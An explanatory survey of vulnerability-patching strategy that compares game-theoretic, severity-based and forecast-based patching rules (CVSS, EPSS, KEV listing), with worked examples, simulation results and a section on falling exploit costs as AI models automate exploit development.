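At a cost of 0.595, listed-first is better in replay by 3.0% of the status-quo loss, but score-first is better by 4.7% once the attacker responds. Most of the change comes from the number of exploits the attacker builds, which averages 3.68 against listed-first and 3.19 against score-first. The attacker builds more against listed-first because a defender who waits for the catalog leaves unlisted flaws open longer.

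Score-first doesn't deter the worst attacks, however. Attackers build fewer exploits under this rule, which reduces the loss by 88.4 from the replay estimate, but the exploits they still build are more damaging, which adds back 46.4.

For this pair of rules, reversals occurred at only three of the 21 costs tested. The reversal at a cost of 0.595 disappeared when the attacker could finish only one exploit per period. In larger games with 32 flaws, the two methods again disagreed at intermediate costs, by larger margins.

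Jiang and colleagues also measured how much a planner loses by relying on replay. They chose the best split of the budget between listed flaws and score order twice, once by replay and once allowing for the attacker's response, assuming that 30% of organisations adopted the result. The split chosen by replay did worse by 0.72% of the status-quo loss, less than the 2% they had set in advance as large enough to matter. So in these simulations replay was unreliable for comparing some pairs of rules but acceptable for tuning a mixture of them.

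The attacker's response depends on how many organisations they believe follow the rule. In the two-flaw example, let *a* be the share of organisations the attacker believes use listed-first, with the rest keeping the status quo. An exploit for A then earns 340.6 + 39.3*a*. If it costs 360, building it is profitable once *a* passes 0.49, and above that share score-first is the better rule. In the 1,600 random games with a cost of 0.595, the ranking of the rules reverses when the attacker believes that about 43% of organisations follow the new rule, with an uncertainty range of 32% to 54%. In these calculations, every organisation has adopted the rule and only the attacker's belief varies.

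An organisation choosing a rule only for itself can compare its own losses under different rules by replaying past attacks, because one firm's policy hardly changes what a mass attacker earns. Jiang and colleagues prove this for the limit in which the share of adopters shrinks to zero. The same reasoning doesn't hold for a software platform that builds a rule into its default settings, or for CISA, whose 2026 directive covers US federal agencies. Their rules can cover enough organisations to change what attackers earn. A widely used rule also redirects attacks onto organisations that don't follow it.

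### Ranking by predicted exploitation

Some teams first patch the flaws most likely to be exploited according to a statistical forecast, such as the public Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Jiang and colleagues built a simpler forecast for their simulated world. They fitted it to the exploits that the attacker develops under the status quo, using facts available when a flaw is published, such as the number of exposed copies and the score. They then kept the forecast fixed while defenders patched in order of predicted probability.

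At a relative cost of 0.707, this rule is better than score-first by 2.6% of the status-quo loss in replay, but worse by 11.9% after defenders adopt it. The forecast also becomes less accurate, because attackers avoid the flaws it prioritizes for patching. It ranks 65% of pairs of flaws correctly by exploitation probability under score-first and 57% under its own rule, compared with 50% for guessing. The two methods disagree about this rule at 12 of the 21 costs, a much wider band than for listed-first.

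A drop in accuracy is not in itself a bad sign, because a good rule prevents some of the attacks that the forecast predicts. Jiang and colleagues tested an ideal forecast that gave the exact probabilities under the status quo. Its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points after adoption, but its loss was still 139 points lower than that of score-first.

The probability-only rule fails mainly because it ignores how much damage each flaw does. Multiplying the forecast by the score corrects this and gives a 1.1% gain over score-first after adoption.

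Retraining the forecast on new attacks didn't solve the problem. Over ten rounds, the rule swung between roughly matching score-first and losing to it by more than 10%, probably because the forecast and the attackers kept reacting to each other. When the forecast relies on the number of exposed copies, the most damaging flaws stay open and attackers move to them. The next forecast then relies on the score, so attackers return to the widely exposed flaws, and the cycle repeats. Averaging over all earlier rounds reduced the swings, but at this cost the rule still lost to score-first by about 2%, while replay still showed a gain.

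### How far to trust the simulation

The results come from a model with one attacker, who has no skill level or type, so the defender has no prior to set. The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss apart from the cost of exploits, so the harmful fixes described earlier can't arise in the same way. The attacker also knows every flaw's exposure and the exact patching rule.

In the simulation, the gains from different exploits add up. But Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers rarely use a second flaw in a software version they can already attack, which suggests that the second exploit is often worth much less than the first. They also found that attackers took years to change exploits, whereas the simulated attacker responds to a new rule before the first period. If real attackers respond slowly, replay may be accurate for some time after defenders adopt a rule.

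Jiang and colleagues invented the exploit costs and the quality of the score rather than calibrating them to data, so readers cannot use the cost scale to tell which rule is better for a particular organisation. The simulation does show whether each rule performs better or worse as exploit costs fall.

### Cheaper exploits

Exploits have recently become much cheaper to build. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports that AI agents searched the Linux kernel in a single run and produced patches for 948 flaws that let a local user take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in API fees. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*, reports that the agents built working exploits for all 948.

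That comes to $1,279 per exploit for the whole workflow, including an average of $359 to write the exploit. Jiang and colleagues cite both figures and note that OpenAI presents them as upper bounds. Both are averages per success, which Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones, so they include failed attempts. An agent that succeeds once in 20 tries at $18 a try has an expected cost of $360 per exploit, and its low success rate matters little if it can keep trying.

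Other published costs are higher but support a similar conclusion. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* reports that Mohan Pedhapati, a security executive, used Claude Opus to attack the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord. The API fees were $2,283, and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time brought the total to roughly $6,283. A Google programme pays $10,000 for a valid exploit of this kind.

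Anthropic describes a simulated test that measured both the cost and the revenue of attacking smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Among 2,849 newly deployed contracts, GPT-5 found two unknown flaws and built exploits worth $3,694 at an API cost of $3,476. The profit was $218, but at a tenth of the API cost it would have been over $3,300.

These prices don't yet apply to every attacker. OpenAI has given only selected security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the kernel search, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). An attacker coming in over the internet would also have to pay for another exploit to get onto the machine.

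Cheaper exploits make smaller groups of victims worth attacking. The blogger lucavauda's *Failure got cheap* quotes a 2025 formula from Carlini and colleagues, in which an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. With the revenue and patching rates from the work-averse example, an exploit that costs $50,000 needs 10,000 newly reachable machines to break even, while one that costs $1,279 needs 256. Rarity has given some protection to software that few organisations run, but most of that protection disappears at the lower cost.

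A second exploit for the same software version is still worth nothing to attackers while the first one works. But once defenders block the first, a replacement costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, and following the advice to filter out only the exploited flaw becomes much riskier.

The best available guide to patching rules is a variant in which Jiang and colleagues took two inputs from public records: the share of flaws that attackers can reach over a network (74%) and the share they can exploit automatically (23%). The other inputs stayed synthetic. The table compares two rules with score-first after the attacker responds.

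| Relative cost of an exploit | Share of flaws the attacker exploits under the status quo | Listed-first compared with score-first | Probability-only compared with score-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | 2% | better by 91 | no clear difference |
| 1.682 | 4% | better by 138 | no clear difference |
| 1.000 | 20% | better by 182 | no clear difference |
| 0.707 | 38% | better by 55 | worse by 29 |
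| 0.500 | 55% | worse by 43 | worse by 59 |
| 0.177 | 79% | worse by 92 | worse by 91 |

When exploits are expensive, listed-first is clearly the better rule, and replay understates its advantage. At an exploit cost of 2.000, replay gives an advantage of 15 points instead of 91, probably because it doesn't account for deterrence. As exploits get cheaper, most flaws end up in the catalog, and being listed no longer distinguishes the urgent ones. Listed-first also spreads its budget over all the listed flaws without regard to damage. Listed-then-score corrects this and usually did better than listed-first, but at low exploit costs it too could do worse than score-first.

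In this variant, a 70% fall in exploit cost, from 1.682 to 0.500, is enough to make score-first the better rule. Attackers now exploit only a few per cent of published flaws, which resembles the top rows, although Jiang and colleagues warn against reading their shares as real exploitation rates. Automation may also lift the limit on how many exploits an attacker can finish at once, one of the conditions that kept listed-first ahead.

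How much score-first benefits from cheap exploits depends on the accuracy of its score. With the original inputs, a perfect score beat listed-first at any relative cost below about 1.28. A score that ordered only 55% of pairs correctly, slightly better than chance, did so only below about 0.42. Knowing in advance how much damage each flaw could do to the organisation is therefore more valuable when exploits are cheap. The CVSS base score leaves this information out.

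Falling exploit costs also make it less accurate to assign arsenals by skill, as the Bayesian game does. Anthropic reports that people without expertise could use its Mythos Preview model to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities. With such a model, a script kiddie's arsenal could approach a specialist's, and a defender who kept the old skill levels would underestimate what script kiddies can exploit.

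## When the defender is wrong about the attackers

An expert judges the skill levels and the prior in the game, and can easily get both wrong. Sengupta and colleagues tested how much the defender loses from a wrong prior, but only for the choice of configurations.

### The test of the prior

They changed the probability of one attacker type at a time, by between −100% and +100% of its original value in steps of 10%, and scaled the other two in proportion so that the total stayed at 1. For example, if the mainstream hacker's probability falls by 90%, from 0.50 to 0.05, the script kiddie's rises from 0.15 to 0.285 and the database hacker's from 0.35 to 0.665.

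The test treats the changed prior as the truth. The defender keeps the mix that was best for the original prior and earns a reward *Ro*. The best mix for the true prior would earn *Rn*. The printed formula for the "normalised loss in rewards" (NLR) is

NLR = (*Rn* − *Ro*) / *Rn*.

Sengupta and colleagues add that NLR is never negative, but their formula makes it negative, because every reward in this game is a loss. If *Rn* is −2 and *Ro* is −3, the formula gives −0.5. The version that matches their text divides by the size of *Rn*, ignoring its sign:

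NLR = (*Rn* − *Ro*) / |*Rn*|.

This gives 0.5, so the defender loses 50% more than necessary.

| | Recommended mix | Uniform random switching |
|---|---|---|
| Average NLR over 60 cases | 0.061 | 0.88 |
| Largest NLR | 2.35 | 9 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that their mix is more robust to a wrong prior. They report an NLR of zero when the defender misjudges the probability of facing the mainstream or database hacker, but large losses when the defender underestimates the probability of facing the script kiddie.

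The comparison is a little unfair because uniform random switching doesn't use the prior. Its NLR is already 0.54 when the prior is exactly right, based on the reported losses of 5 and 3.25.

### Where the figures come from

The explanation about the script kiddie doesn't fit the model. Without the mainstream hacker, nobody can attack Python, so the defender should always run it. The recommended mix runs PHP half the time, so its NLR in that case can't be zero. Doubling the script kiddie's probability, the largest increase in the test, can't produce an NLR above 1.43, because it at most doubles the loss from the recommended mix and lowers the loss from any other mix by at most 18%.

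The figures make sense if the team's software treated PostgreSQL flaws as harmless, as their other results suggested, and switching was free. Suppose also that the best PHP and Python flaws each cause the defender a loss of 10. The table shows the case where the mainstream hacker's true probability is 0.05 instead of 0.50.

| Mix | Loss from script kiddie | Loss from mainstream hacker | Loss from database hacker | Total | NLR |
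|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended mix | 1.425 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.675 | 2.35 |
| Uniform random switching | 1.425 | 0.25 | 3.325 | 5 | 9 |
| Always Python with PostgreSQL (the best) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both maximum values match exactly. The same assumptions also give the published average of 0.061 for the recommended mix, if NLR is counted as zero in the one case where it is undefined because the best loss is zero. For uniform random switching, they give an average of 0.82 instead of the published 0.88. Three matches out of four are still strong evidence that the PostgreSQL flaws did no damage in the team's calculations.

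In this reconstruction, the recommended mix has a positive NLR in only four of the 60 cases. In all four, a mainstream hacker is 60% to 90% less likely than the defender thought. The script kiddie is more likely than the defender thought, which may be what the team meant.

Counting the PostgreSQL flaws changes the conclusion. Under the assumptions of the earlier recalculation, the lowest possible loss for the prior in the table is 3.54. The recommended mix has a loss of 5.93, worse than the 5 from uniform random switching. The corrected mix, which uses PHP half the time and MySQL 34% of the time, has a loss of 3.92, only 11% above the minimum.

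Small errors in the prior do limited harm. Each type's choice of attack depends on what the defender does, not on how likely the type is, so the loss from any fixed plan changes linearly with the prior. No type can cause a loss of more than 10, so assigning 5 percentage points of probability to the wrong types adds at most 1 to the defender's loss.

Errors about attackers' skill have no such limit. Under the corrected skill rule, raising the mainstream hacker's PHP skill from 6 to 6.1 would let half of all attackers exploit CVE-2014-0185, which has the maximum impact. The 2017 test didn't vary skill levels.

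### The best fixes depend on the prior

The test also did not cover the choice of fixes. In the example with flaws *a*, *b* and *c*, let *p* be the probability that the attacker is one who can use *a* or *b*. With two fixes, patching *a* and *b* leaves a loss of 6(1 − *p*), and patching *c* with either of the others leaves 10*p*. The two losses are equal at *p* = 0.375, so the defender should patch *a* and *b* if *p* is higher and include *c* if it is lower.

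A defender who believes that *p* is 0.5 will fix *a* and *b* and expect to lose 3. If *p* is really 0.2, the expected loss is 4.8, compared with 2 if the defender had fixed *c*.

If the expert gives only a range for the prior, such as 0.1 to 0.6, the defender could choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss or the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between a plan's loss and the lowest loss possible for the same prior. Under either rule, the defender only needs to check the ends of the range, because each plan's loss is linear in the prior.

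| Plan | Loss at *p* = 0.1 | Loss at *p* = 0.6 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix *a* and *b* | 5.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Fix *c* with *a* or *b* | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Fix *a* and *b* at five of eight sites, *c* and *a* at the other three | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.75 |

Worst-case planning favours fixing *a* and *b*, whereas minimising regret favours fixing *c*. A company with eight similar sites can do better on both criteria by patching some sites one way and the rest the other way, which gives an average loss of 3.75 per site for every value of *p*. This works only if attackers arrive at sites by chance, because an attacker who compares the sites will pick one where the flaw they can exploit is still open.

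The single optimisation program for fixes and configurations can handle several priors with a small change. The defender lists the plausible priors, adds an unknown *W*, and requires *W* to be at least the expected loss under each of them. Minimising *W* then minimises the worst-case expected loss. To minimise worst-case regret instead, the defender first solves the original program once for each prior, then subtracts the best loss for that prior from the expected loss in its condition.

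### Robust plans in practice

Zhang and Malacaria tested robust planning on attack graphs where the defender is uncertain about how well each control works, not about who the attackers are. They assume that each control's multiplier lies in a known interval and draw random scenarios from those intervals.

Regret here is the risk under the chosen plan divided by the lowest risk possible in the same scenario. In one example, the defender chooses between two pairs of controls, each of which protects every path. The multipliers are about 0.3 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, give or take 50%. In the worst case for the first pair, its multiplier is 0.45 and the second's is 0.2, a regret of 2.25. In the worst case for the second pair, its multiplier is 0.6 and the first's is 0.15, a regret of 4. The defender should therefore buy the first pair, which has the lower worst-case regret.

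Their other method minimises the product of the risks over all scenarios. Minimising regret limits the worst case, at least over the sampled scenarios. The product method doesn't guarantee this, but it did slightly better on average. With 50% uncertainty, it cut the average risk by 6% to 12% compared with a plan based on the midpoint of each interval, while minimising regret cut it by 6% to 10%. Planning for the weakest possible controls did 9% to 39% worse than the midpoint plan. Zhang and Malacaria tested the plans on 1,000 new scenarios for each random graph, drawn from the same intervals as the scenarios used for planning. A defender whose intervals are wrong would have less protection.

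The product method needs care when the defender is uncertain about attacker types. If one prior rules out every attacker who can use *a* or *b*, fixing *c* gives a loss of zero under that prior. The product is then also zero, however large the loss from this plan is under the other priors.

### Learning from attacks

A defender could also do without a prior and learn from experience. Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2022), in *Moving Target Defense under Uncertainty for Web Applications*, assume that the defender knows the switching costs and sees the loss after each round, but knows nothing about the attackers or the vulnerabilities. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the average loss from each configuration. In each round it does the following:

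1. Occasionally, it picks a configuration at random, to keep learning about all of them.
2. Otherwise, it adds a little random noise to the estimates, includes the cost of switching, and picks the configuration that looks cheapest.
3. It updates the estimate for the configuration it ran. A loss in a configuration that it picks a tenth of the time counts ten times, to make up for the rounds in which it saw nothing.

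In the longer version of the paper, Viswanathan and colleagues explain why this algorithm has no useful guarantee. Similar algorithms provably do almost as well in the long run as the best single configuration when there are no switching costs, but if there are switching costs and attackers react to past choices, no algorithm is guaranteed to shrink its average shortfall to zero.

The evidence is therefore experimental. On randomly generated applications with NVD scores, against attackers who respond optimally to the configurations they have seen, the algorithm's gain over uniform random switching was 71%, 72% and 430% larger than the gains of three other learning methods. It roughly matched the method of Sengupta and colleagues, which was given every payoff in advance. On the 2017 web application, no method was clearly best. The 2017 strategy did poorly there because it switched about 500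 times in 1,000 rounds, as often as a defender who chooses between two configurations at random, with equal odds, every round.

This algorithm's drawback for patching is that it learns about configurations, not individual vulnerabilities. The version that Viswanathan and colleagues use to choose fixes needs the list of vulnerabilities, the prior over attacker types, and observations of which type attacked and what it tried to exploit. If the defender doesn't know the types, they suggest treating all attackers as a single type, which loses the information needed to choose between *a* and *c*.

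Counting attacks could settle that choice fairly quickly. If the true *p* is 0.2, a few dozen recorded attacks would usually show that it is below 0.375. But the defender has to count them before patching. Once *a* and *b* are fixed, the logs contain only attacks on *c*, and a defender who updated the prior from them would wrongly conclude that the attackers who relied on *a* and *b* never existed.

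### Planning over many rounds

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) drops a different assumption, that the defender knows the payoffs and switching costs in advance. The defender learns them in a simulator instead. The game has a state, which for the web application is the running configuration, and the defender has a separate mix for each state. After each simulated attack, the algorithm updates its estimate of what that combination of moves is worth, including the value of the state it leads to. It then solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game with the new estimates. Including the value of the next state corrects the planning in the 2017 version, which looked only one move ahead.

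Learning in simulation doesn't correct a wrong prior, because the defender supplies the probabilities of the attacker types and simulates their attacks. Sengupta and Kambhampati note that a defender facing real attackers should update the prior after each attack, but they think learning this way would need far more attacks than a defender could observe.

The paper also includes a proof that the algorithm converges to the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof appears to have a gap, because it compares two sets of estimates as if each attacker would respond to both in the same way. But if an attacker values two attacks at 5 and 4.99, a tiny change in the estimates can change which one it chooses, and the defender's loss can jump from 2 to 8.

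In the web application test, the learned policy beat uniform random switching in all four states and the 2017 strategy in the two states that strategy uses. In those two states its reward was close to zero, the highest possible. This is hard to reconcile with the published game, where the mainstream hacker can always attack whichever language runs more often, so the defender should lose about 2.5 a round.

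*A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling* (2024) also points out that this model relies on a predefined distribution of attacker types. *Adaptive moving target defense in web applications and networks using factored MDP* (2025) instead feeds attackers' responses into the defender's plan as they happen and needs no predefined attacker payoffs.

### Attackers who misread the game

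Attackers can also be wrong, for example when a misleading version number makes them think that a patched server is still vulnerable. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) models this as a hypergame, a game in which the players have different beliefs about what game they are playing. An attacker's type here is what they believe about the system. The defender knows the real system and the probability of each type.

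They look for an equilibrium in which both sides respond optimally to what they believe and neither sees the other do anything unexpected. Otherwise, an attacker might realise that their picture is wrong and change plans. They prove two results:

- If a certain set of linear equations has a solution, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also an equilibrium of this kind.
- If the defender's prior is close enough to the true one, the defender's equilibrium strategy is still an equilibrium strategy under the wrong prior.

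In random games with five to ten targets and types, the equations never gave a false positive and identified at least 75% of the cases in which the Stackelberg strategy was such an equilibrium. For the second result, Zhang and colleagues mapped the strategies for every prior over three types in two random games, and most of the strategies stayed the same under small changes in the prior.

The model has the same covered and uncovered payoffs as the guarding games of Korzhyk and colleagues, so it fits secret patches on one configuration but not switching between configurations. The second result also gives no threshold for how close the estimate of *p* must be. With two secret fixes for *a*, *b* and *c*, the earlier plan for *p* = 0.5 (always fix *c* and toss a coin between *a* and *b*) is the best only until *p* reaches 6/11, or about 0.545, so an expert who estimates *p* at 0.5 when it is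 0.55 is outside the guarantee. The extra loss there is tiny, and at *p* = 0.6 it is only 0.6.

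## What records of real exploitation say about selective patching

Sengupta and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all tested their patching rules by calculation or simulation. None compared organisations that patched according to a game with organisations that patched some other way. The nearest real-world evidence comes from studies that apply a patching rule to a list of known flaws and check which of those flaws attackers exploited. These studies give good evidence that defenders should choose which flaws to fix, but very little evidence about whether defenders would choose better with a game than with a ranking.

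### Coverage, efficiency and random patching

Most of these studies use two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the defender fixed, and efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited. Empirical Security, whose team helped create a widely used exploitation forecast, explains in *Introducing EPSS v4* that these are new names for recall and precision.

Random patching gives a baseline for both. Suppose a firm has *N* open flaws, attackers will exploit *X* of them, and the firm fixes a fraction *e* of the flaws at random. On average it fixes *eX* of the exploited flaws, so

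expected coverage = *eX* / *X* = *e*

expected efficiency = *eX* / *eN* = *X* / *N*.

Coverage therefore equals the fraction of flaws the firm fixes. However many it fixes, efficiency equals the base rate, which is the share of all flaws that attackers exploit.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 open flaws, of which attackers will exploit 500. It fixes 1,500 flaws, or 15%, the monthly rate of the median firm in the Cyentia Institute's data.

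| Rule | Exploited flaws among the 1,500 fixed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patching (average) | 75 | 15% | 5% |
| A fairly good forecast | 300 | 60% | 20% |
| Perfect foresight | 500 | 100% | 33% |

The forecast has four times the coverage and four times the efficiency of random patching. These two ratios are always equal, so either one is enough to compare a rule with random patching. The last row shows how much the firm could gain by selecting, because it has enough capacity to fix every flaw that attackers will use if it knows which ones they are.

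### Ranking by severity

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, ran an early test of CVSS using a method from medicine. Researchers can link smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients with otherwise similar people who don't have the disease. Allodi and Massacci compared 1,277 flaws that Symantec's security products had detected in attacks with random samples from three lists: the NVD, a list of 114 flaws in exploit kits sold on the black market, and a public database of demonstration exploits. They chose flaws with impact grades similar to those of the attacked ones, and repeated the draw 400 times.

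| Source of the sample | Attacked, if CVSS is 6 or more | Attacked, if CVSS is below 6 | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 points |
| Demonstration exploits | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 points |
| Exploit kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 points |

Allodi and Massacci conclude that fixing a flaw just because it has a high CVSS score barely reduces risk. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 43% for the benefit of seat belts.

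The difference of 3.5 points is small mainly because attackers use so few flaws. A flaw in the first row that scored 6 or more was 3.6 times as likely to be attacked as one that scored lower. The rule is still poor, because 77% of the flaws in that sample scored at least 6. A defender who fixed them all would cover 92% of the attacked flaws, only 1.2 times as many as by fixing 77% at random.

The matching also weakens CVSS a little, because impact is the largest component of the score and comparing flaws of similar impact removes some of the information in it. The choice of what to match can change the result a lot. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) matched flaws by software and year instead, and reports a 23% risk reduction from fixing all flaws that score 4 or more, 13,715 in total.

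Whether a flaw appears in an exploit kit matters more than its score. Symantec had recorded attacks on 76% of the flaws in kits, but on only 2% of the NVD flaws that appeared in neither of the other two lists. Patching the flaws in kits would therefore be very efficient, but it would cover only about 6% of the attacked flaws.

Jay Jacobs and colleagues, who built exploitation forecasts, published two later papers that allow the same comparison with random patching: *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). The last column of the table divides coverage by the share of flaws fixed.

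| Data | CVSS rule | Share of flaws fixed | Coverage | Coverage compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci, without matching | 6 or more | 56% | 79% | 1.4 times |
| Allodi and Massacci, without matching | 9 or more | 14% | 48% | 3.4 times |
| *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* | 9 or more | 12% | 25% | 2.0 times |
| *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* | 10 | 7% | 15% | 2.3 times |
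| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* | 7 or more | 58% | 82% | 1.4 times |

Ranking by CVSS is only a little better than patching at random. The broad rules that many teams follow do about 1.4 times as well as random patching, in data from both 2013 and 2023.

In a 2019 conference talk, Jacobs and Michael Roytman compared several patching rules with random patching, and their well-known result looks worse for CVSS. According to Kaspersky's *RSAC 2019*, fixing only flaws with a CVSS score of 10 had an efficiency of 23% and a coverage of 7%, the same as random patching. Choosing flaws by vendor was about half as effective as random patching. A vendor rule can do that badly only if it picks flaws that are less dangerous than average.

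If the rule matched random patching, the base rate must have been 23%. But the same account reports that 5,000 of 108,000 flaws, or about 5%, were both present in real systems and exploited. It also reports that 77% of CVEs had no published exploit, which leaves 23% that did. The talk therefore probably counted a flaw as dangerous if anyone had published an exploit for it. A score of 10 may be useless for predicting published exploits and still help predict attacks.

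Jacobs and colleagues followed this with a journal paper in 2020. It compares a machine-learning model with rules based on CVSS, known exploits and descriptive tags, according to SoS-VO's *What's the Best Approach to Patching Vulnerabilities?*. *SecScore* (2024) reports that the model predicts exploitation "in the wild", not the publication of exploits, and has good accuracy, efficiency and coverage compared with CVSS.

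### Ranking by forecast

EPSS grew out of this work. Every day it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each CVE within the next 30 days. The model uses the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS grades, online mentions and any public exploit code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). It doesn't estimate the damage from an attack or account for an organisation's defences, and outsiders can't inspect its data or code.

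*SecScore* reports that its inputs grew from 16 in the first version to 1,477 in the third. Over the same period, a combined measure of efficiency and coverage, on which a perfect forecast scores 1, rose from 0.299 to 0.728.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* reports that the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can cover 82% of exploited vulnerabilities by fixing 7.3% of all published CVEs. Fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more gives the same coverage but requires fixing 58.1% of them. The EPSS coverage is 11 times what patching the same number of CVEs at random would achieve. The paper also compares two rules that it treats as requiring equal effort. Fixing CVEs with CVSS scores of 9.1 or more covered 33.5% of exploited vulnerabilities, and 6.1% of the CVEs fixed were exploited (the rule's efficiency). The EPSS rule had 90.4% coverage and 24.1%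 efficiency.

The people who build EPSS produced those figures from their own record of attacks. An independent test found smaller but still large gains. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) looked at each CVE 30 days after publication, using only the scores available that day. They left out flaws already in CISA's KEV catalog, selected a fixed share of the rest by CVSS and by EPSS, and counted how many entered the catalog in the next 180 days. The table's random column gives the average result of choosing the same number of flaws at random.

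| CVEs published | Share selected | Number selected | Random | CVSS | EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 (40 later listed) | 1% | 384 | 0.4 | 5 | 8 |
| | 5% | 1,919 | 2.0 | 5 | 16 |
| | 10% | 3,837 | 4.0 | 9 | 20 |
| January to March 2026 (11 later listed) | 1% | 152 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| | 5% | 758 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| | 10% | 1,515 | 1.1 | 5 | 3 |

With the 5% budget, EPSS caught eight times as many of the 2025 flaws as random patching would, and CVSS caught 2.5 times as many. Random patching would match or beat CVSS's 2025 result about one time in 20, so that modest advantage could be due to chance. In early 2026, CVSS caught one more flaw than EPSS, but 11 flaws are too few to show which is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection.

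CVSS is hard to use in this test because thousands of flaws share the same score. In the 2025 data, 241 flaws scored above 9.8 and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8. A defender choosing 1,919 flaws has to take 1,678 of them from the group tied at 9.8, which the score can't rank. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by taking the oldest first. Depending on how a defender breaks them, CVSS could catch from 3 to 9 of the 40 flaws, which is still fewer than EPSS.

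The score does predict listing at the very top of its range. About 1.2% of the flaws scored above 9.8 were later listed, 12 times the base rate. Among flaws scored exactly 9.8, the share was 0.16%, only 1.5 times the base rate.

It also matters who assigned the scores. At 30 days, 34 of the 40 flaws had a score from at least one source, but only 6 had one from NIST's own analysts. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed the scores from other organisations, CVSS caught 1 of the 40 flaws instead of 5. A team that built the Bayesian game from NIST's scores alone at that point would have left out 34 of the 40 flaws, and NIST has since cut back its scoring.

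Scores also change quickly. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and it was in both the CVSS and EPSS selections. By day 30, its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, but Martinuz and Ceravolo were using a newer NIST score of 8.8, which removed it from the CVSS selection. CISA listed it as exploited in March 2026.

Attackers exploit many flaws before a monthly review would catch them. The 2025 data contain 132 flaws that reached the KEV catalog within 210 days of publication. CISA had listed 70 of them by the seventh day and 92 by the thirtieth. Suppose a defender reviews flaws at 30 days, patches everything already in the catalog, and patches another 5% of all flaws. Choosing those extra flaws at random would cover 71% of the 132, using CVSS would cover 73%, and using EPSS would cover 82%. Most of this coverage comes from the catalog,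 though it usually lists a flaw only after attackers have begun to use it.

The test used the fourth version of EPSS. The fifth came out on 15 June 2026, and in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* its developers call it a 23% improvement. EPSS does not account for damage, so it resembles the probability-only rule that Jiang and colleagues simulated. Once attackers responded to that rule, it did worse than a severity ranking for many values of the exploit cost.

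### How many flaws do attackers use?

The answer depends on the record.

| Record | Exploited flaws | Share of the flaws considered |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec's products, to 2013 | 1,277 of 49,599 | 2.6% |
| Exploitation activity collected for EPSS, in a typical month of 2025 | about 12,000 | at most about 6% |
| KEV listings in the 180 days after a 30-day review, 2025 | 40 of 38,368 | 0.1% |

The 6% is based on the roughly 189,000 published CVEs implied by the 2023 paper, and the total has grown since. The KEV figure is much lower because it covers only new listings of recent flaws, while the EPSS record also includes old flaws that attackers still use.

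Because of these differences, efficiency figures from different studies cannot be compared. The EPSS selection had an efficiency of 0.83% in the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo and 24.1% in the developers' own test. Most of that gap comes from the different base rates. Comparing each rule with random patching on the same record is safer.

None of these records is complete. Allodi and Massacci warn that an antivirus company is less likely to see an attack aimed at one organisation. Martinuz and Ceravolo point out that a flaw's absence from the KEV catalog doesn't mean that nobody has exploited it. If a record misses half of the exploited flaws at random, then on average a rule's measured efficiency halves but its measured coverage stays the same. If the record mostly misses attacks on unusual software, rules that favour popular software will appear to have better coverage than they do.

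A record that lists each flaw once also does not show how many attacks used it. As of 27 October 2026, CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were exploiting, but the extent of successful attacks was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

Coverage, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a defender patches, can differ greatly from the share of attacks blocked because attacks are concentrated on a few vulnerabilities. Allodi and Massacci's 2015 conference paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, cites earlier research in which as few as 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for about 90% of attacks. Suppose 100 exploited vulnerabilities follow that pattern, with ten of them drawing 90% of the attacks. A defender who patches those ten has a coverage of 10% and blocks 90%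 of the attacks. One who patches 45 of the others has a coverage of 45% and blocks about 5%. Patching a random fraction *e* of the vulnerabilities gives, on average, a coverage of *e* and blocks a fraction *e* of the attacks. Judged by coverage alone, a good rule can therefore look no better than random patching, and a nearly useless one can look good.

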